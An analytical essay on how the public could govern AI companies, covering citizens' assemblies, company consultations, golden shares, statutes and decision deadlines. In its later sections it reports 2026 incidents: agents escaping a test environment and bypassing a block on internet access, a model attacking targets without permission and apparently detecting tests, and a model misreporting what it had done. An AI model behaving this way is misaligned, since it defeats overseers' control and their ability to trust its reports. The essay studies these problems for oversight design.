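A random draw can leave out small groups entirely. If a group makes up 1% of the population, each seat has a 99% chance of going to someone else, so the chance that the group gets none of 100 seats is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Germany has roughly 1% of the world's people, so more than a third of 100-seat world assemblies would include no Germans. With 1,000 seats, the risk would nearly vanish and the margin of error would fall to about 3 points, but the members could no longer all talk to one another.

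Only 2–5% of people typically accept an invitation, according to Flanigan and colleagues. At 3%, the organisers would need to invite about 13,300 people to get 400 volunteers. The 10-point margin covers only bad luck in the draw, and low acceptance can add a separate error if some groups accept more often than others. Suppose half the population worries about AI, but worried people accept at a rate of 4% and everyone else at 2%. Two-thirds of the volunteers would be worried, so a fair draw of 100 members would include about 67 worried people. Sending more invitations wouldn't help, because the new volunteers would be unrepresentative in the same way.

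Quotas reduce both errors for the traits they cover. If exactly 50 of the 100 members must be women, the margin of error for sex disappears. Reserving a seat for the 1% group removes the 37% risk, if someone from the group volunteers. In a pool of 400, the chance that nobody does is about 2% if members of the group accept as often as other people, and about 13% if they accept half as often. But the organisers can't reserve a seat for every minority or set a quota for a trait they never asked about.

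Quotas can cover opinions too. According to *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies*, Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met between January and May 2020, set quotas for attitudes to climate change. The French convention did not, and its members were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people than the general population. An assembly on AI should therefore set quotas for attitudes to AI and probably for trust, since people who distrust institutions may be the least likely to accept an invitation from one.

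### What France and Ireland did with the results

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French convention after the Yellow Vest protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. He promised to pass its proposals "without filter" to voters, parliament or the government. The members had to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They approved 149 proposals, most by very large majorities. Macron accepted 146 and rejected three, including a 4% tax on company dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

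The government then reworked the proposals into its own bill. It estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, and its independent climate council thought even that was too optimistic. The members met again in February 2021 and gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them seem to have given zeros in protest, regardless of what the government had done. The members gave an average of 7.6 when asked how far citizens' assemblies in general could improve democratic life.

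Ireland's governments followed two famous recommendations more closely. In 2013, a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. After a parliamentary committee studied the proposal, 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. Giraudet and colleagues call Ireland an important exception, because politicians elsewhere have mostly adopted only the recommendations they liked.

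The Irish questions were easier to act on because they were narrow enough for a ballot paper, and voters would have made the final decision anyway, since only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution. The French convention produced a long list of measures, which gave opponents many things to lobby against. An AI assembly would therefore be more likely to succeed if it answered a specific question, such as whether companies may sell AI companions to children, than if it tried to write a complete AI policy.

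Voters don't always agree with an assembly. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments on families and care by large majorities. Both were based on a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording.

### What companies and governments have tried on AI

Most of the large public consultations on AI have come from AI companies. The figures for Meta are from Landemore's August 2026 essay in Noema magazine, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

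| Process | Participants | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discuss harassment in small online groups | Meta held two more forums |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Discuss chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data storage | Meta kept the decisions for itself |
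| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them | A research model, and one new principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams | Test ways of collecting public input | Advice that OpenAI did not have to follow |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 residents chosen by lot | Discuss AI over three weekends | Advice to Belgian and EU politicians |
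| OpenAI's collective alignment work, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Rank a model's possible answers | Changes to some of OpenAI's rules for its models |

The Anthropic experiment is the best documented. Claude's training uses a "constitution", a set of principles for judging the model's answers. Anthropic's staff had written the existing one, and the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, then asked a sample of American adults to write another. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. Anthropic kept the statements that had enough support in both groups Polis found.

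Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution did as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and people found it just as helpful and harmless. It was less biased across all nine social categories in a standard test, especially disability, so public input may have made it somewhat fairer.

But the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to a citizens' assembly. Participants voted on an average of 34 statements each, without hearing from experts or discussing the evidence. The organisers used a screening test to admit only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, takes vague contributions such as "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that the organisers had told people too little.

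The consensus rule also meant that some of the disagreements that most needed a decision went unresolved. Anthropic left out a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty first, because neither had support in both groups. A chatbot's answers must still reflect some balance between the two, and without a public decision its developer chooses that balance.

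The experiment had a modest effect on the real product. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the public exercise for it. But according to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution the company published in January 2026, with comments from the model and a few outside experts. She notes that in 2025 Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, so it could easily have asked more people.

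OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The Odyssean Institute is harsher and compares it to market research. OpenAI's work in 2025 had a more direct effect. The company compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed some of the passages where they didn't, but decided for itself which changes to accept.

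A company that consults the public can ignore an answer it dislikes. If a Meta forum opposed a profitable new feature, Meta could launch it anyway, whereas an assembly with power over the company could delay the launch. Such an assembly would need a legal right to have its decisions carried out, and someone other than the company would have to set the question, choose the experts and pay the bills.

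Governments rarely give an assembly that much power either. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that assemblies can make binding decisions, but the vast majority have only contributed to policymaking. Belgium's panel was independent of AI companies, but it first met in February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act. It could still advise on later policy, but it was too late to shape the Act.

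Ninety-nine people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public met in Edinburgh for a day in spring 2026 to discuss AI. They wanted a permanent UK citizens' assembly on the subject, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The organisers called the event a "stakeholder assembly", and many of those present had a professional interest in AI, so their support for an assembly drawn by lot doesn't show that a randomly chosen group would agree.

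### Proposals for assemblies with more power

Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI in November 2023 prompted an early proposal to hold AI companies accountable through citizens' assemblies. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas argue that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four directors had decided to dismiss Altman and explained their decision only vaguely.

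A public assembly would have had to give its reasons, and employees might have found it harder to defy a cross-section of the public than four directors they distrusted. But the staff won because they could all leave for Microsoft, and an assembly drawn by lot wouldn't have taken that option away.

*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by the nonprofit One Project, proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA). One Project's co-founder, Justin Rosenstein, also co-founded the software company Asana. Citizens' assemblies would set AI's goals and "red lines", and a body of technical experts would turn them into enforceable standards. Governments would handle most enforcement, for instance by denying advanced chips to companies that broke the rules. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI.

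Chip controls would give GAIA real power, because only a few countries control the supply. But those countries would have to act against their own companies on the orders of an assembly that none of them controls. One Project also overstates the French precedent by calling the convention's recommendations "binding", when the government and parliament were free to change them.

A group of Yale students designed an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, or AIRA. Its assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries, who would meet in person for two weeks and pass rules by a two-thirds majority. Each meeting would have new members. A committee of 25 specialists, confirmed by the assembly, would enforce the rules, and private arbitrators would settle disputes with companies. At the French cost per member per day, each meeting would cost about €35 million, and international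 travel and interpreters would probably add a lot more.

Arbitration is a clever choice because courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' decisions. But the arbitrators could bind only companies that had accepted AIRA's jurisdiction, and a reckless company could refuse it.

The students also misapply a statistic when they say that about 1,067 people are enough to represent the world within a 3% margin of error. That is true of a random sample of the world's population, but they would choose six people per country. China and India together have about 35% of the world's people and would get 1% of the seats. The students chose equal numbers so that a few large countries wouldn't dominate, and the United Nations General Assembly gives countries equal votes for a similar reason. This is a defensible way to represent countries, but we would learn little from the result about what most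 people in the world want.

In her 2026 essay, Landemore puts speed first. She would ideally hold assemblies in as many countries as possible and finish with a global one, but she fears that AI is moving too fast for that. Her alternative has three tiers:

- AI companies use their own products to ask people everywhere what they want from AI and what it should never do. The models summarise the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
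- People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, send their results to a global assembly, which can approve, change or replace the earlier versions.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, so the first tier could reach more people than any government can. But a large sample isn't necessarily representative. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had relied heavily on lists of telephone subscribers and car owners, who were richer than most voters, and many recipients never replied. AI users who choose to answer a chatbot's questions would be unrepresentative too.

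Landemore admits this problem and others. She cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which found that their apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's and that they reduced the world's moral diversity. If such a model summarised a billion answers, some views might get lost, and outsiders would struggle to find out which. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own rules.

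Landemore answers that the slower tiers would correct the quick draft. That depends on somebody paying for them after the companies have a document they can describe as the public's view. The first tier seems useful for finding out what people worry about and where regions disagree, but it would be a poor source of authority. Even the finished constitution would not be legally binding, though she hopes it would gain influence slowly, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

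### Which questions suit an assembly

Some supporters of assemblies would give them a narrower job than running all AI policy. An assembly that meets at weekends for several months is good at weighing values but bad at handling emergencies. The table applies this distinction to four kinds of work.

| Work | Example | Does it suit an assembly? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and acceptable risk | How much extra risk of misuse should people accept in return for faster medical research? | Yes, because people can reasonably disagree and there is time to discuss it |
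| Diagnosing an incident | How did a group of AI agents get out of a test environment? | No, because specialists need to work quickly, often with secret information |
| Responding to an emergency | Should the company shut down a model tonight? | Only by setting limits in advance for the people who must decide |
| Reviewing what happened | Did the company respect those limits? | Yes, with help from independent investigators |

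During OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the company resumed testing three days after its agents crashed a server, too soon for any assembly to have met. But a year earlier, an assembly could have required any test of hacking ability to stop after a suspected escape and restart only with an outside expert's permission. Afterwards, a new assembly could have judged whether OpenAI had followed the rule and whether the rule was strict enough.

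Values and technical facts are harder to separate than the table suggests. Suppose an assembly decides that a model may not raise the yearly risk of a deadly pandemic by more than one in a million. Nobody can measure such a small risk reliably, so the experts who estimated it would in effect decide which models to allow. This could give GAIA's technical body a lot of power. Assemblies should therefore state their limits in terms that outsiders can check, as the rule about restarting a test does.

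### Experts, organisers and everyone else

The French assembly's members learned a great deal, although the usual objection to assemblies is that ordinary people know too little about complicated subjects. In a survey at the end, 92% of respondents named outside experts among their most important sources. Lawyers helped the members turn their ideas into draft laws, and some of their proposals went well beyond what the experts had suggested.

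Nobody calculated whether the 149 measures would together meet the 40% target. The members received only rough ratings of each block of measures, a few days before the final vote. The main problem was a lack of support, since no legislator could have done the calculation alone either. An assembly on AI would need staff who could test its proposals while it was still drafting them. For example, if it wanted a model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses but still help doctors, the staff would have to find out whether current methods could do both.

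The organisers have more influence than the members may realise. In France they divided the work into five themes based on how people use energy, which left nuclear power and other energy supply issues largely out of the discussion. Giraudet and colleagues saw organisers give their own opinions and experts push for particular measures. Members voted on the proposals in 44 blocks, so they couldn't reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block. This probably raised the approval rates.

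The members could still resist. They refused to discuss a carbon tax after a few of them interrupted a session on it, and they rejected most of the referendums some organisers favoured. The researchers conclude that the members remained responsible for the result. Several of the study's co-authors, including Hélène Landemore, have a professional interest in assemblies, but the study includes plenty of unflattering details.

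An AI company would have more ways to steer an assembly, because it knows things about its models that nobody else does. Under AIRA's rules, companies could nominate experts and would speak at the start of each meeting. It would be safer to let members call their own witnesses and demand documents. A standing assembly could also choose its own topics, so that a government or company couldn't avoid a subject by never calling a meeting. Berg and colleagues propose a standing assembly for the European Union that would replace a third of its members every four months, which would keep some experienced members.

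The most serious objection is that people who weren't drawn didn't choose the members and can't vote them out. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont calls assemblies a "shortcut" that bypasses the public if governments rely on them too much. At the first French session, 19% of the members who answered a survey said they would speak for the broader public, while 36% said they would speak for themselves. The public sent in about 3,400 suggestions through a website, and the convention hardly used them.

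AIRA's designers reply that members are accountable because they must give reasons in public. Short terms also leave lobbyists little time to win them over. But giving reasons is a weak form of accountability if nobody can act on bad ones, and a member who serves for only two weeks has little to fear. The French convention also kept its group discussions and drafting confidential from the sixth session on, to protect members from outside pressure.

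A vote by the whole population or an elected parliament would give everyone else a say. Many members of the French assembly didn't want a referendum, partly because they thought other people would be less well informed and partly because they feared having to campaign. They might have won, since surveys found that more than 65% of the public supported each measure proposed for a referendum. A country can hold a referendum even if assembly members are reluctant, and Ireland's constitution requires one for any amendment. But a global assembly on AI would have no world electorate or parliament to submit its decisions to.

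## Giving a public body power over a company's decisions

An assembly can vote to stop a model, but the company has to obey only if a law, a contract or its own charter makes the vote binding. Elected councils and public funds with a few ordinary shares have the same problem. A public body can gain legal power over a company's decisions in seven main ways.

| Instrument | Who must agree | Who can revoke it | Who can enforce it |
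|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The managers or the board | The same people, at any time | Usually nobody, unless it misled customers or investors |
| Charter clause | The board, then holders of a majority of the votes | The same people, unless the charter demands more | Stockholders, in court |
| Special share that elects directors | As for a charter clause | As for a charter clause, but normally only with the holder's consent | The holder |
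| Golden share with a veto | As for a charter clause | As for a charter clause, but normally only with the holder's consent | The holder |
| Settlement with an attorney general | The company and the attorney general | The two together, though a later attorney general may simply ignore it | The attorney general |
| Licence condition | A regulator acting under a statute | The regulator, a court or the legislature | The regulator, who can fine the company or withdraw the licence |
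| Statute | The legislature, and usually a president or governor | A later legislature, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | Whoever the statute names |

### From promises to statutes

A company can quickly make and change its own promises. In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, OpenAI announced that its board could overrule him on high-risk models, according to SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023). The safety committee it set up in May 2024 could only make recommendations. In September 2024, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches, according to Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). OpenAI could have reversed any of these decisions by itself until the attorneys general made the committee's powers a condition of the restructuring.

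A company can also let a promise lapse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. It last updated the framework in April 2025. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had strengthened its protections by then, but had developed them under pressure.

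A statute is harder to ignore. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets this law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the older document, but says only that it "may" ask for their input in the newer one. The company seems to have promised less where breaking a promise could lead to a fine.

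Under a licence, the company must get permission before it acts. The operator of a British nuclear reactor needs the regulator's consent to restart it after a periodic shutdown. No American regulator has this power over AI models, and the current administration doesn't seem to want it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. OpenAI has argued that policymakers have limited time to set lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

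### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, however small a fraction of the company it represents. The best-known recent example is in US Steel. President Biden blocked the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it in June, after the companies signed a security agreement and gave the US government a golden share.

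US Steel now needs the government's consent to cut the investment Nippon promised, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, or transfer production or jobs abroad. It also needs consent to close or idle certain plants within set periods. The government can appoint one director, but the share gives it no claim on profit. While Trump is president, he or someone he designates holds the vetoes. Afterwards, the Treasury and Commerce departments will hold them.

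The share proved useful within three months. In September 2025 US Steel told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. The commerce secretary reportedly warned the chief executive that Trump would use his veto, and the company dropped the plan.

A public body with a golden share in an AI company could have a veto over a few decisions, such as releasing a model above a stated danger level, restarting tests after an escape, or moving the company's legal home abroad. The company would have to explain each of these decisions when it asked for consent, so the veto would also give the body information. But the body couldn't use a veto to make the company do something, such as hire more safety researchers.

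The US Steel share also belongs to one politician, who can use it for purposes that have little to do with national security. The government got the share because Nippon needed its permission to complete the purchase. Anthropic and OpenAI don't need such permission to keep operating, so a government would have to find other leverage or pass a law.

### Legal obstacles

**Directors' duties.** A director chosen by the public owes the company the same duties as the other directors, but an outside body with a veto normally doesn't. The legal question is whether directors may give away that much of their authority. In February 2024 a Delaware judge struck down most of a contract that let the founder of Moelis & Company, an investment bank, veto nearly everything the board did. That summer the state legislature changed the law to let boards sign contracts with present or future stockholders that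 require somebody else's consent to particular actions. If the board agreed, a public body that bought a single share could therefore get a veto without a stockholder vote. The directors would still have to be able to defend the contract as good for the company.

**Shareholder approval.** A new charter clause needs the board's support and a majority of shareholder votes. Anthropic's founders have that majority in the general vote, but any class of shares whose rights the clause would harm may have to approve it separately. At OpenAI, the Foundation must approve most new shares that carry a vote on directors. Nasdaq generally bars listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights by issuing shares with more votes, so Anthropic would have to check whether the rule allowed a golden share. US Steel didn't have this problem because Nippon owned all of it.

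In Delaware, a merger can cancel a class of shares without a separate vote by its holders, unless the charter gives them one. A golden share should therefore include a veto over mergers.

A failed safety test can move a company's share price. If Anthropic told a public fund about one before telling the market, securities rules would generally require the fund to keep the news secret and stop trading until Anthropic announced it. A fund that sells shares every year to pay dividends would need either a fixed selling schedule or a strict separation between its traders and the staff who receive such news. A hundred assembly members would be harder to supervise, since each could pass the news to friends or relatives who trade. They should agree not to trade AI shares during their term, and should see market-moving results only when they need them for a decision.

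A veto in a company's charter applies to its decisions everywhere, while a statute can cover every company in a market but has little force outside it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, but only within the EU. European governments would also have trouble copying the US government's golden share in US Steel. The EU's top court has struck down several golden shares, including Britain's in the airport operator BAA in 2003, because they could deter investors from other member states.

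### Sharing decisions with the people affected

A public body can have power over a company's decisions by helping write the rules that companies must follow, even if it holds no shares or board seat. The Harvard Law Review's 2025 chapter, *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, proposes that government and the people affected by AI regulate it together. Under co-governance, the people affected share the authority to make decisions and stay involved for months or years.

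The best example in the chapter is participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people. More than 14,000 residents a year met in neighbourhood, regional and thematic assemblies to decide how to spend over 10% of the city's budget. The city's legislature had to approve their decisions, and the residents then monitored how the city carried them out. According to research cited in the chapter, corruption and the political use of public money fell.

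The chapter mainly argues that everyone should have a say in AI because it will affect everyone. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. At a 2023 Senate hearing, AI executives asked for regulation, and senators seemed glad to let them help draft it. Groups outside the industry would be harder to ignore if they had a share in the decision and stayed involved after the first draft. Another hope expressed in the chapter is that these groups would protect small developers of open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and modify, from rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

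This is a persuasive case for a permanent role, but it leaves most of the design open. The chapter mentions citizens' assemblies, government liaisons with local communities, and public comment on draft rules as possible methods, but doesn't claim to be exhaustive. It doesn't specify which groups would take part or whose decision would stand if they disagreed with the regulator.

Its examples of co-governance in AI are also much weaker than Porto Alegre. In 2024 a US government agency asked for comments on AI models with publicly available weights and received 332. The commenters could not decide anything, so this was consultation rather than co-governance. Porto Alegre's residents also knew which streets needed paving. Patients and call-centre workers know how AI affects them, but they can't tell whether an unreleased model is deceptive without someone else's test results.

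Co-governance would work best on top of a statute or licence. The regulator would have the legal power, and the statute would reserve some seats and decisions for affected groups.

### Information, staff and money

A body with a veto needs the company's confidential test results, including the raw records, because a summary from the company isn't enough. *Not For Private Gain* reports that OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. If the monitors are off, even an honest manager may have nothing to report. The body's staff should be able to check the monitoring and talk to employees without a manager in the room.

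A public body needs **independent technical staff** because test results can be hard to interpret. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked software suppliers in simulations without permission. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes one of the institute's researchers, who was still worried because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. An assembly member or a retired judge would need an expert from outside OpenAI to explain how much that matters.

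The need to keep a company's records secure limits how many people can see all of them. A full report on how a model broke into a server, for example, is close to a set of instructions for repeating the attack. Staff with security clearance could read the records at the company's offices, and the members could decide from a written summary that leaves out the method of attack. The members would then depend heavily on their staff, so at least a few members should have clearance too.

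The body also needs **a budget that the company can't cut**. A trust can have its own endowment, while a public body could receive a levy fixed by statute. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a levy of 0.1% would raise $40 million a year, enough for 80 staff at $500,000 each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. But Congress decides how much it may spend, so a levy gives a regulator less protection from politicians than from the industry.

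### A deadline for each decision

Some decisions can't wait for a public body to meet. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. No outside body could have assessed the alert and voted in that time. But an outside body could have required the company, months earlier, to stop any run automatically when such an alert sounds.

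| Time available | Decision | Who should act | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Containing an agent that has escaped | The company, under a standing rule | The run stays off |
| Days | Restarting the run | The public body's technical staff | No restart |
| Two to six weeks | Releasing a new model | The body's members, with advice from staff | The company may release an ordinary model, but not one above a stated danger level |
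| Months | Setting the acceptable level of risk | An assembly, a legislature or both | The old rule continues |

The last column, which shows what happens if the public body doesn't act, matters as much as the deadlines. Under US merger rules, companies planning a large deal usually wait 30 days and may then go ahead unless the government acts. A new drug can't go on sale until the regulator approves it, however long that takes. When silence counts as approval, a company can get its way by sending the public body more paperwork than it can review before the deadline. Counting silence as refusal lets an understaffed body hold back a useful product for months without defending the delay. Refusal by default is better reserved for the most dangerous models.

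The company also needs a deadline for telling people what happened. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The company could have notified them within 24 hours, even if it didn't yet know the cause.

### Who could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went beyond the task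 it had permission for, sometimes by trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

OpenAI's management most likely decided to delay the release, though the public accounts don't name who made the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained it, and Reporter.gr attributes it to the company. According to RTVI's *Требования безопасности вынудили OpenAI отложить выпуск новой версии ИИ*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, OpenAI's leadership put off the release. That would fit the *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. None of these accounts describes a vote by the committee, though it may have had an unreported role.

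As a thought experiment based on this real event, suppose the safety team had its results on 21 September and management wanted to launch anyway on 12 October. Both dates and the disagreement are invented.

A trustee board like Anthropic's could have asked for the results if somebody had told it they existed. It would then have had to persuade the directors it elected or replace them. With candidates ready, it might have managed this by 9 October, three days before the launch. OpenAI's committee was in a much better position. Its chair receives the same papers as the company's directors, so he could have known about the results within a day or two of their reaching the board. The committee could then have halted the release at its next meeting. It had also gained Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation had announced earlier that month. But the members are part-time, and without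 staff of their own they would have had to rely on OpenAI's safety team to tell them how bad the results were.

A **public shareholder** with ordinary shares would probably have heard nothing before the launch. Delaware law lets stockholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but the company has five business days to respond, and if it refuses, the stockholder has to go to court. The fund would also have needed a reason to ask. With 5% of the votes, it could have complained afterwards. A large enough holding could have let it replace directors, but organising a stockholder vote would probably have taken more than three weeks.

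If the same fund had held a golden share, it could have acted in time. Management would have had to request consent, perhaps on 22 September, and attach the test results. The fund's staff would have had more than two weeks to examine them before the fund refused.

**Elected directors** could have read the results as soon as they reached the board, and demanded a special meeting that week. If they held four of the twelve seats, they would have needed at least three other directors to vote with them to win. If they lost, they could have insisted that the minutes record their reasons, or resigned, but they couldn't have told their voters why because the results were confidential.

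An assembly chosen by lot in September would still have been recruiting members on 12 October. An assembly that had met a year earlier could have barred companies from releasing a model that misreports its own actions more often than the model it replaces, until an outside evaluator confirms that the problem is fixed. That rule would have applied as soon as the results came in.

Such a rule would settle how much unauthorised action to accept in exchange for a more persistent assistant, a question that the safety team had to answer for everybody. Jain said that developers have to balance keeping a model within its limits against making it "lazy", meaning too quick to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor. Engineers can measure both tendencies, but how to balance them is a question of values.

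Comparing a model with its predecessor has a weakness, though, because the predecessor may be dangerous too. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and on the day of OpenAI's announcement the UK institute reported that Astra had made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. To act on that report, a public body would have needed the power to order a recall as well as to block new releases.

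OpenAI also kept the shelved model's underlying version, which it plans to develop into future products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May for California and the EU, mainly covers models the company has released. It also covers some internal uses, but only for risks that come from getting around human oversight. A public body should therefore have some authority over development, as the Foundation's committee does.

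Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but calls it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made it. He notes that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models, and that competitors might not show the same restraint. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether to release them. The case supports his worry about incentives, since OpenAI lost a product just before its developer conference and could have chosen otherwise. There is less support for him on the question of who knows most about a model, because OpenAI's own testers seem to have found the problems. A government regulator would have needed their results or the ability to run similar tests itself.

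### What the White House accord adds

The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six technology leaders. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

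1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and after release, and keep them from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor could be an improvement. An auditor who looked at OpenAI's monitoring in June 2026 might have noticed that it didn't cover the hacking tests. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

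The board committee adds less at OpenAI, where the Foundation's committee already does much of this work. At a company without such a body, the committee would at least make some directors responsible for reading the auditor's report.

Neither the auditor nor the committee represents the public. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended, not how much risk people are willing to accept. The committee's members are directors, and the public has no more say in choosing them than before. The accord is also a company promise, as defined in the first table. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under the accord, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

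The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codifies them, it could let a public body appoint the auditors and require them to send their findings to that body and the company's board on the same day.
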